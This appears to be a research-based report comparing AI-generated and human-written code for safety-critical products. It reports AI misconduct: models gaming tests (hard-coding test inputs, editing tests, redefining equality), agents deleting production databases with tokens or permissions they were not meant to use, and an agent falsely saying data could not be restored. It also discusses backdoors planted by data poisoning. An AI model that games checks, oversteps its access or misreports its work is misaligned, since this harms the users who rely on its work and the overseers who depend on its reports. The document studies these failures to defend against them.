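Only the last line meets the requirement, but all three earn the same score. If training rewards passing the test, it will strengthen the first two solutions as much as the correct one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A reviewer would probably notice the first line, which checks for the test's exact input, but the second looks like ordinary code with a slightly wrong limit.

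*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* gives direct evidence that training can cause this. In the experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model shortcuts that depended on the situation, and the model sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar tasks. It did not develop broader harmful behaviour, unlike the models in a 2025 study by Anthropic. The shortcuts alone still matter for safety-critical code, because a model with no harmful aim can write software that stops a pump only at the tested pressure.

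In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often finished models take such shortcuts. They changed tests to contradict the written specification, for example by demanding a result of 3 where the correct answer was 2, and told the models to follow the specification and not to change the tests. A model could pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counted as a failure to follow instructions.

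GPT-5 cheated to pass the tests in 76% of tasks based on repairs to real software projects, but in only 2.9% of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test input or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

The wording of the request had a large effect. On one set of short problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger software tasks, giving it a way to hand the problem to a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. This was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1. Preventing the models from editing tests blocked one method but left the others available.

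These models date from 2025. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's later evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview took shortcuts in 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and in 20.0% when instructed not to. Those rates were down from 45.0% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the percentages do not show a trend across the two studies.

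Impossible tasks are artificial, though real projects do contain incorrect tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that could be completed, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query.

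Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed hidden tests. The gap between the two pass rates tended to grow with program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap was about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in code. In one extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the test inputs instead of compiling anything.

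Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a likely reason is that they could not make the features work together. The stored answers are clearly a shortcut, but failing to combine two features may be an ordinary mistake. Either way, passing the tests that an agent can see gives a manufacturer only weak evidence that the whole system works.

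Repairs can have the same problem. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents sometimes passed the checks by making a system recover temporarily instead of fixing the cause. For example, an agent might set a pump's sensor software to restart whenever it hangs. The pump would pass the test but still lose pressure readings from time to time.

### Deliberately corrupted training data

An attacker may also try to bias a model deliberately by placing harmful material where developers are likely to collect training data. This is called data poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

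Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, as researchers used to assume. If so, large models would be harder to poison. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to create a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish.

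About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of it, a share used in earlier research, would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

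The study made models produce gibberish, which is easy to induce and to notice, so it does not show that anyone can make a commercial model write dangerous control software. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier research found harder to induce. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, though only gradually.

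A backdoor that weakened code for only one type of product, such as a pump, would be especially worrying in safety-critical software. The manufacturer might test the model on hundreds of other tasks and find nothing wrong. But if engineers freeze the generated code before release, the backdoor can affect the pump only through that code. They can still find the missing check or unsafe limit there, even if they never discover what triggers the backdoor.

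### How the CSET report's warnings have held up

In a November 2024 report, Ji and colleagues divided the risks of AI-generated code into three categories: models that produce insecure code, attacks on the models themselves, and later effects on the wider software ecosystem. They tested five models that are now old, including GPT-4, and their report predates most of this evidence.

The report's warning about insecure code has the most support. In its own test, almost half of the code samples contained bugs, many serious, although the researchers had chosen requests likely to produce them. They also warned about invented packages, which Churilov still found in 2026 models. Establishing how often current models produce vulnerabilities, and whether people produce fewer, requires direct comparisons.

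Later research partly supports the warning about attacks on models. The poisoning study made one kind of attack look more practical, but it tested only models that researchers had poisoned themselves. Slopsquatting has gone further outside the laboratory, since at least one package name invented by a model now has a record of malware. The attacker must query a model to learn which names it invents, but need not alter the model or its training data.

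The third category included a feedback loop in which programmers publish AI-generated code, developers train new models on it, and those models repeat its faults. An insecure pattern could become more common with each round of training. Ji and colleagues called the effect on future models unknown, and none of the later studies described here measures it. The loop is plausible, but developers may interrupt it by filtering their training data or rewarding secure code.

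### Why one model's bias can reach many products

If a model tends to make a particular mistake, it can affect every company that uses the model, whereas a programmer's bad habit affects only the products that person works on. The total number of faults need not be higher. 200 programmers who each make a mistake in 1% of their functions produce as many faults as one model with a 1% fault rate doing the same work. But the programmers will tend to make different mistakes, while many of the model's may be the same one, such as omitting a check for stale sensor readings. The same sensor failure could then make pumps from several manufacturers fail.

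Common-mode faults also become more likely when two teams use the same model to write supposedly independent programs, or when the AI checking the code has learned the same pattern as the AI that wrote it.

Switching to another company's model provides only partial protection against invented package names. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names. These were fewer than 5% of the distinct invented names, but his counts imply that they made up about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) more reassuringly found that newer models mostly invent one-off names. The findings are compatible, because most invented names can be rare while a few account for many of the errors. The studies also used different models and requests.

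The overlap varied between pairs of models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 (34%) of the 1,005 package names that either invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same company, shared only about 18%. Using models from two companies therefore does not guarantee more varied mistakes than using two models from one. Churilov suggests that the overlap comes from shared public training data and from models extending familiar naming rules too far, but he did not test either explanation. Package names are a special case, and the study does not show that models overlap as much in the safety checks they omit.

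Human-written software can also spread faults widely. Programmers copy the same forum answers, and thousands of products may include the same library. But a library has a name and a version number, so manufacturers can search for the affected products when someone finds a fault in it. Code from a language model usually carries no such label once a programmer has pasted it into a project. A vendor that corrects its model will improve future code, but the pumps already in hospitals will keep the fault until their manufacturers find it. That search will be much easier for a company that recorded which model produced each function and from what prompt.

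## Which code has more defects and vulnerabilities when the two are compared?

A fair comparison gives human and AI authors the same tasks and checks their code with the same tools. The largest study to do this found that neither kind of code was better overall. AI-generated code had more vulnerabilities in Python and Java, but human code had the most high-severity ones in C, which programmers use for much embedded software. The result in C depends on whether vulnerabilities are counted per function or per line.

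### The same functions, written by people and by models

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from more than 34,000 public projects. Each function came with a short description of what it does. The researchers gave this description, with the function's name and inputs, to three AI models, and each wrote its own version. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

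The researchers then checked every version with static analysis, which inspects code without running it and reports patterns known to cause faults. They used Semgrep to look for vulnerabilities. The table shows how many functions had at least one such finding.

| Language | Functions | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 285,249 | 15,835 (5.6%) | 22,864 (8.0%) | 22,878 (8.0%) | 16,316 (5.7%) |
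| Java | 221,795 | 6,660 (3.0%) | 18,144 (8.2%) | 43,386 (19.6%) | 13,620 (6.1%) |
| C | 280,518 | 24,976 (8.9%) | 26,315 (9.4%) | 25,551 (9.1%) | 18,839 (6.7%) |

Much of the gap in Java would probably matter little in a brake controller. Two problems, sensitive information written to log files and debugging code left in the program, made up 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's findings. In Python, one of the largest differences was in command injection, where an attacker inserts instructions into a command that the program passes to the operating system. GPT-3.5 Turbo's code had 13,419 of these findings, and human code had 2,243. Many small controllers have no operating system that accepts such commands, although the computers that build and test their software do.

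An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), covered only Python and Java and reported that AI-generated code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Adding C in the later version changed the conclusion. Both papers use the same Python and Java functions, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Older experiments often had no human code for comparison. In one of the GitHub Copilot experiments of 2021 to 2023, Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its programs, according to Cotroneo and colleagues. The models have changed so much since then that the figure is only of historical interest.

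### Fewer buffer overflows in C, but more race conditions

Semgrep also grades its findings, and the two highest grades are for patterns that are clearly risky whatever the surrounding code does. In C, human-written code had 13,565 findings in these grades, compared with 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder, 6,580 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 5,941 for gpt-oss-20B.

Buffer overflows account for nearly all of the difference. The imaginary pump had this kind of fault, which let a long drug name spill into the memory that held the infusion rate. Buffer overflows made up half of all vulnerability findings in human C code, and the models' code had 23% to 51% fewer of them.

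But every model's code had more race conditions than the human code. There were 3,089 findings in the human code, 3,739 in Qwen2.5-Coder's, 5,231 in gpt-oss-20B's and 6,593 in DeepSeek-Coder's. In these race conditions, a program checks something and acts on it later, when it may have changed. For example, a pump's software might check that a settings file is valid and then open it after another program has replaced it. The Therac-25's race condition arose between two parts of the program, so a tool that examines one function at a time would probably have missed it.

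Which mix of faults is safer depends on the product. Race conditions are unlikely in a controller that does one thing at a time in a fixed order, but a long message can still overflow its memory. A device that runs many tasks at once is more prone to race conditions.

### Counting per function or per line

The models wrote much shorter functions than people did, and a shorter function has fewer lines that could contain faults. The table below adjusts the C results for length.

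| Author of the C code | High-severity findings | Mean lines per function | High-severity findings per 1,000 lines | Functions missing or unreadable to the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,565 | 26.41 | 1.8 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5,941 | 14.51 | 1.5 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6,580 | 12.51 | 1.9 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11,491 | 7.05 | 5.8 | 13.2% |

The rates per 1,000 lines are calculated from the paper's figures; Improta and colleagues do not report them. For example, 280,518 human functions averaging 26.41 lines come to about 7.41 million lines, so 13,565 findings is a rate of 1.8 per 1,000. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Coder no longer does better than people, and DeepSeek-Coder has about three times the human rate. Only gpt-oss-20B still has a lower rate than people, and only slightly.

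The last column also affects the comparison, because Semgrep cannot report a vulnerability in code it cannot read. The average lengths exclude unreadable functions, so the line counts should probably exclude them too. The rates then rise to 2.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 6.7 for DeepSeek-Coder, but only to 1.9 for human code, and the rate for gpt-oss-20B stays at 1.5. In a real project, the compiler would reject most unreadable functions, so they would waste time without endangering anyone.

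Whether it is fairer to compare defects per function or per line depends on why the AI version is shorter. If it does the same job in fewer lines, comparing per function is fairer. For example, if a medical pump needs one pressure check, a longer check does not protect the patient any better. Comparing per line would also make padded code look safer, because harmless extra lines lower the defect density.

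If the AI version is shorter because it does less, counting defects per function can make it look better than it is. The short sensor check in the previous section took four lines instead of eight and lacked three of the four required checks. Counting defects per line would remove some of this advantage, but it would still not count the missing checks as faults. Static analysis often cannot detect a missing check because it examines the code without the requirements.

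Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. This is plausible for DeepSeek-Coder, which wrote 7 lines on average, compared with 26 for people. But the researchers did not test whether any of the functions worked, and some of the extra human lines may provide features that were not in the short description. Counting each unmet requirement as a fault would be a better measure, but the public functions have no written requirements detailed enough for this.

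### What the ordinary defects suggest

Defects other than vulnerabilities give some evidence that the models left things out. In C, a second tool found 17,435 unused inputs in human code, 22,567 in code from gpt-oss-20B, 52,932 in code from Qwen2.5-Coder and 87,606 in code from DeepSeek-Coder. The models had received the list of inputs and then written functions that ignored some of them. If the pump's sensor check received the current time but never used it, the tool would report only an unused input, but the real fault would be the missing check for stale readings.

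DeepSeek-Coder's code also often did not check whether an operation it called had succeeded, with 17,010 such findings in C. An infusion pump with this fault could fail to save a new rate and carry on as if it had saved it.

The overall number of defects is less informative. Between 42% and 49% of the C functions had at least one defect finding, whether a person or a model wrote them. The most common warning in human C code was about neighbouring inputs of the same type, which another programmer might supply in the wrong order. This warning depends on the function's list of inputs, which the models had copied from the human version. In Java, 34% of human-written functions had a defect, while the models ranged from 27% for Qwen2.5-Coder to 70% for DeepSeek-Coder, so the choice of model mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the code.

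The study compared published human code with first drafts from models that are now old. The human programmers could compile their functions, see the rest of the project and fix mistakes over time, while the models had a short description and one attempt. A coding agent with a compiler would have corrected some of the models' faults. The human code is also not typical of safety-critical software, because most of the public projects it came from did not have to meet a safety standard.

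### A 2026 model on tasks chosen for their problems

Improta and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 (released by Anthropic in May 2026), on 600 of the tasks, 200 in each language. The table shows the percentage of tasks with at least one vulnerability finding and the percentage with at least one high-severity finding.

| Language | Any finding, human | Any finding, Opus 4.8 | High severity, human | High severity, Opus 4.8 |
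|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Opus 4.8 wrote functions almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C. Its code had about as many ordinary defects as human code, with 933 findings compared with 947. A larger share of its functions had vulnerability findings than human code in every language, but only the difference in Python was clearly too large to be chance. The difference in C was borderline. In C, Opus 4.8 had 18 race-condition findings and human code had 9, which fits the pattern of the older models, although the numbers are small.

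These percentages do not show how often Opus 4.8 writes vulnerable code in general, because the researchers chose tasks likely to cause problems. A task qualified only if at least two of the older models had each produced three or more findings on it, with at least one type of problem in common. Human code also had a higher rate on these tasks. Human C code had a vulnerability finding in 40% of the selected tasks, compared with 8.9% of the full collection.

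The selection may also make Opus 4.8 look worse next to human code. Tasks qualified because the older models had made mistakes on them, whether or not people had. A new model with similar weaknesses will therefore do worse on these tasks, relative to people, than on a random sample. On 62.8% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 had at least one finding of the type that had qualified the task. This may mean that different companies' models share weaknesses, which would make common-mode faults more likely. But some tasks may require code that triggers the warning, such as a function meant to run a system command.

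### Production code from an automotive company

The comparison closest to safety-critical practice uses code from AUMOVIO. Zinovyeva and colleagues took 822 functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++, from the company's production software and had AI models write them again. AUMOVIO's engineers wrote the originals before the company introduced its AI assistant. The researchers trained their own versions of one model, Qwen3-32B, on data that excluded these functions.

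They scored the code against coding and architecture rules inspired by automotive standards, including MISRA, a set of rules for C and C++ that prohibits constructs with unsafe or unclear behaviour. The coding rules included checking a memory address before using it. The architecture rules covered how parts of the software should be separated and connected. The table shows the average number of violations per function.

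| Author | C coding rules | C architecture rules | C++ coding rules | C++ architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on AUMOVIO code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on AUMOVIO code without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
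| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |

Every model did better than the engineers in C, but Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the AI-generated code was better. Their checkers search for patterns in the text of one function, so they counted a violation whenever the engineers relied on a check made elsewhere in the program. The models added checks for invalid addresses and array limits almost everywhere, which improved their scores, but repeating such checks makes it harder to establish how long the code will take to run.

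The models also had the advantage of instructions that included the rules the checkers used to score them. Giving a working assistant these rules is reasonable, but it means the scores partly measure how well a model follows rules it has been given. In C++, where the rules put more weight on the company's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest violations of the coding rules. The differences on the C++ architecture rules were too small to mean much.

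These results also weaken the assumption in the larger study, by Improta and colleagues, that false alarms mostly cancel out when the same tool checks every author's code. Improta and colleagues accept that an author's style can affect this. At AUMOVIO, style may have decided the result in C. The company's engineers and the models handled the same risk in different places, and the checkers recognised only one of the methods. Zinovyeva and colleagues reported no compilation or test results, so their study does not show whether the generated functions met their requirements.

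The nine developers in AUMOVIO's pilot of the assistant were more cautious than the scores might suggest. When asked how often its code followed the rules, one answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never". On average, they rated their overall experience 3.89 out of 5 and improved productivity 4.67 out of 7. The researchers describe the separate checking tool as the most used, but it received four votes, while generating and editing code received three each. Developers also ran the checker on code they had written themselves, which is a more useful result.

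Six of the eight developers who stated a preference chose models that received the company's rules and context only through their instructions over models with extra training on the company's code. The developers may have been responding to speed, because some of the preferred models answered in 15 to 29 seconds, while the models with extra training took 85 to 94 seconds.

### Tests of MISRA compliance

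Two smaller studies used PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analysis tool, to check AI-generated code against MISRA rules. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums, which are used to detect corrupted data. The request called for full MISRA compliance, but each program contained between 13 and 67 violations in 52 to 69 lines of code.

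The violation totals are a poor guide to which program was best. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. Twelve of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program came from a single line of test data, and ChatGPT corrected one of the other six when Umer pointed it out.

In a student report from Middle East Technical University, *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) tested six models on two C tasks in December 2025. Gemini averaged only 0.3 rule violations on a checksum task with a detailed specification. The models did much worse on the other task, which was to implement a method of encoding data packets that requires careful handling of memory. Claude had the fewest violations but often produced code that did not work. ChatGPT's code always worked but had more violations because the model added things nobody had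 asked for.

In both studies, following the coding rules was not the same as working correctly. On the packet task, the models often broke the rule that a function should have only one exit point. The longer sensor check in the previous section would also break this rule, because it has five `return` statements, even though it makes every required check. The shorter version would follow the rule but omits three of the required checks.

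Neither study included human programmers, who also break MISRA rules. MISRA C allows a project to depart from some rules if it documents and justifies the exception. One or two short tasks cannot establish how often a model breaks the rules. The studies do show that asking a model to comply is not enough, and that a manufacturer still has to run a checker.

### AI-generated changes in real projects

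Studies of real projects examine AI-generated code after developers have chosen and edited it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits, or recorded code changes, from 6,299 public projects. Each commit was labelled as written with help from one of five AI assistants. The researchers ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to see which problems the commit added or removed.

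About 9% of the commits added at least one problem, with rates from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but may not make it fail. Another 6.0% could cause incorrect behaviour and 4.7% concerned security. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Of the problems that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version checked of each project.

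These problems would have different consequences in safety-critical software. The most common code smell was code that catches every kind of error in the same way, sometimes without doing anything about it, which could hide a failed sensor in an infusion pump. But 82% of the problems in the incorrect behaviour category were references to names that did not exist. In one case, Copilot replaced a number in an Intel project with a named constant that it never defined, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later. A C compiler would normally reject such a mistake, but the projects used Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which can run a program despite it.

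The study has no human baseline, so it does not show whether AI-assisted changes are worse than human ones. Human commits in the same projects might add problems 5% or 15% of the time. The survival rate has the same limitation, because nobody measured how long problems introduced by human programmers lasted in these projects.

Another 2026 study, by Mao and colleagues, does compare human and AI-generated code from real projects, according to Improta and colleagues. But Mao and colleagues had to infer which code came from AI, partly by asking a language model. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using commits that developers had labelled. The labels were correct in all 99 cases they could check by hand, but their method missed unlabelled AI-generated code.

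The comparison by Mao and colleagues would be unfair even with perfect labels, because people and AI do different jobs in real projects. If developers give the AI easier tasks, its code will look better than it would if it did the same tasks people do. Improta and colleagues solved this problem by using matched functions, but this left out the compiling, testing and editing that happen in a real project.

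A rise in complexity is not a reliable sign of more vulnerabilities either. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 807 projects in which code complexity rose and stayed higher after the projects adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. But Improta and colleagues found that complexity had little connection with the number of vulnerabilities once they accounted for the amount of code.

### From a finding to a hazard

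None of these studies measured whether a finding would cause a hazard in a certified system. Semgrep's severity grades reflect how easily an attacker could exploit a pattern, not how badly the result could injure someone. The difference is clear in three faults that an infusion pump might contain:

| Fault in the pump's code | Likely static analysis result | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a drug's name without checking its length | High-severity warning | Possible overdose, or none if another part of the program rejects long names |
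| Stores a value that nothing uses | Minor warning | Usually none |
| Stops the pump above 500 millilitres an hour instead of 50 | No warning | Possible fatal overdose |

The wrong limit is the most dangerous of the three, and none of the counts above would include it. A tool cannot identify 500 as an error without the requirement to check it against. Many of the safety-related spacecraft faults that Lutz studied came from misunderstood requirements, which static analysis is equally unlikely to detect. The comparisons therefore omit a type of fault that has been especially important in human-written systems, and they do not show whether AI models produce it more or less often than people do.

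The counts also describe code before a manufacturer has acted on the warnings. A company making a brake controller would normally run static analysis and investigate the findings, whoever wrote the code. Suppose a model's code has 200 findings and an engineer's has 100, and the company repairs all of them. The model's code needs more repairs, but it makes the finished controller more dangerous only if more faults remain in it than in the engineer's code.

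A direct test would have engineers and models write the same component from the same requirements. Both versions would go through the usual reviews and tests. Researchers would then run the finished devices with failed sensors, mistyped settings and damaged messages, and count how often each became dangerous. Such a trial would be expensive, and at the higher integrity levels, dangerous failures should be so rare that even a long trial might not record one from either version.

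## What happens when a programmer or an AI agent has too much access or breaks the rules?

A programmer who writes faultless code can still do serious harm by breaking a rule on purpose or by running one command on the wrong system. The damage depends largely on access, meaning what a person or program can read, change or delete. Malpractice is knowingly breaking an engineering or legal rule, usually to get a product finished or sold. Sabotage is deliberate damage. When a person or program has more access than a task needs, a small mistake can also harm systems unrelated to the task.

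### Malpractice: Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. The company admitted the details in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected that pattern, it ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it weakened them, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. About 585,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche vehicles had such software.

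Volkswagen's software resembles the pump code that stops only at the exact pressure used in its test, except that Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software was for. Some of them objected, and in November 2006 they took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who approved the software and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

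Internal approval could not stop Volkswagen's emissions scheme because the approvers were part of it. Outside researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence when they tested three cars on the road and measured emissions of up to about 40 times the permitted level in two of them. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015, one employee disobeyed supervisors and told California's regulator the truth. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

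The case concerns pollution, but a manufacturer could hide a safety problem, such as one with brakes or steering, in the same way. An independent tester is more likely to expose it by varying the conditions than by repeating a published test.

### Sabotage: a developer's kill switch

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Ohio, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies as the power management firm Eaton. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. By August 2019 he had introduced code with endless loops that crashed servers. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company removed his name from its directory, and code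 to delete colleagues' profiles.

The company disabled Lu's account on 9 September 2019, and the kill switch affected thousands of users worldwide. The losses came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Reducing Lu's access and then disabling his account were sensible precautions, but neither removed the code he had already installed. The kill switch was called `IsDLEnabledinAD`, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (the system that held the company's user accounts). A colleague who had to approve the code before it ran might well have asked why it checked for one employee.

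Lu attacked a company network, not a product. In the shutdown software of a chemical plant, a similar trigger could pass every test because its author would still be employed when the tests ran. A backdoor in a corrupted model is also hard to find because tests may not activate it.

### Too much access: an outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their spending failed in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon calls the outage a user error and blames a "misconfigured role", meaning a group of permissions that was set incorrectly.

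According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour outage after engineers let an AI coding tool make changes by itself. The tool reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve its changes. Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards. Amazon denies that the AI tool was at fault and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, GeekWire reports.

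According to both accounts, the permissions were wrong, and setting them that way was a human mistake. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But the permissions only explain how the tool was able to delete a working system, not why it did, and an engineer with the same access might not have deleted it.

### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. He had imposed a code freeze, an order to change nothing. Fortune (2025), whose account relies largely on Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent also told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

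Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted data from production, the running system that customers use. The freeze was apparently only an instruction that nothing in the platform enforced. Navneet and Chandra (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, also blame excessive permissions and the lack of human approval for critical operations.

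Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would have limited the damage most, because an agent that ignored the freeze would have deleted only test data.

### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

The best-documented case of 2026 happened in April at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it found that some login details did not match.

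The agent then searched for a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database and the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, so Crane loaded a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct the rest from payments, calendars and emails.

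Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware confirms. Abdelwahab explains in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that people who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command, the volume was deleted immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that customers could create tokens for a single project or environment, but he conceded that the website did not make this option obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. The limits he lists mostly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there, so a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database.

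Both men have a stake in the story, since Crane blames his suppliers and Abdelwahab is defending his employer. But they agree on the command, the source of the token and the missing delay.

### Are these incidents typical?

News reports cannot show how often agents do such things, because nobody reports the tasks that go well. Researchers at Texas A&M University built 108 tests from reported incidents and ran five current models through them, according to ITmedia's *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*. They also built a version of each test without the suspected cause. A program checked the final state of the files and data, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account.

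The researchers reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 tests, but for some they had to use older or weaker models or adjust the test. The current models repeated the mistakes in at most about 30% of cases. Every test contained a known trap, so this figure does not show how often the models fail in everyday work.

In 62 tests there was no attacker, and the agents made mistakes when they met ordinary hazards, such as a production database also used for testing. Of 72 cases with actual harm, the agent acted on the wrong target in 23 and took a serious action without a check or limit in 21. Repeating a rule such as "do not change this" in the request did not prevent most of the harm.

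### How do agents differ from human insiders?

Human malpractice and sabotage usually have a motive that others can look for. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars that could not meet emissions limits. Lu had lost responsibilities, and had searched the internet for ways to gain extra privileges and hide running programs. The PocketOS agent had no known grievance, and it deleted the data while trying to fix a login problem. A manager therefore has no change in behaviour to watch for, and an agent may do damage even after completing a hundred tasks well.

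This also makes it hard to fit agents into categories designed for people. The PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, so the deletion might count as malpractice if a person had done it. But it is unclear what "knowingly" would mean for an agent. A manufacturer can limit an agent's access without answering that question.

Agents can do damage quickly. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent had reportedly written a cleanup script whose safeguard protected linked folders but not the folders inside them. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* is weak evidence for the details because it relies on a Reddit post that the developer later deleted. A person running the same script would have deleted the files just as quickly,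 but an agent can write and run a script within seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to read it.

A company can also run many agents at once. Suppose 50 copies of one model maintain the test computers for a brake controller, and all of them delete old results when a disk fills up. If the disks fill up on the same night, the company could lose old results from every computer before an engineer arrives in the morning. Fifty human technicians could make the same mistake, but they would be less likely to make it at the same time.

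Punishment can deter people but has no obvious effect on a model. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that prosecutors fined Volkswagen and also charged individuals and an engineering supplier. It is unclear from these cases how many other engineers the threat of prison has deterred, but it did not deter the people involved. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes a coding assistant that sent the same file of passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. An engineer's project instructions had directed it to that file for one token. A person can remember a warning, but NordLayer, the security vendor that provided this account, points out that agents do not retain rules between sessions. Penalties can still influence the companies and engineers who decide what an agent may access.

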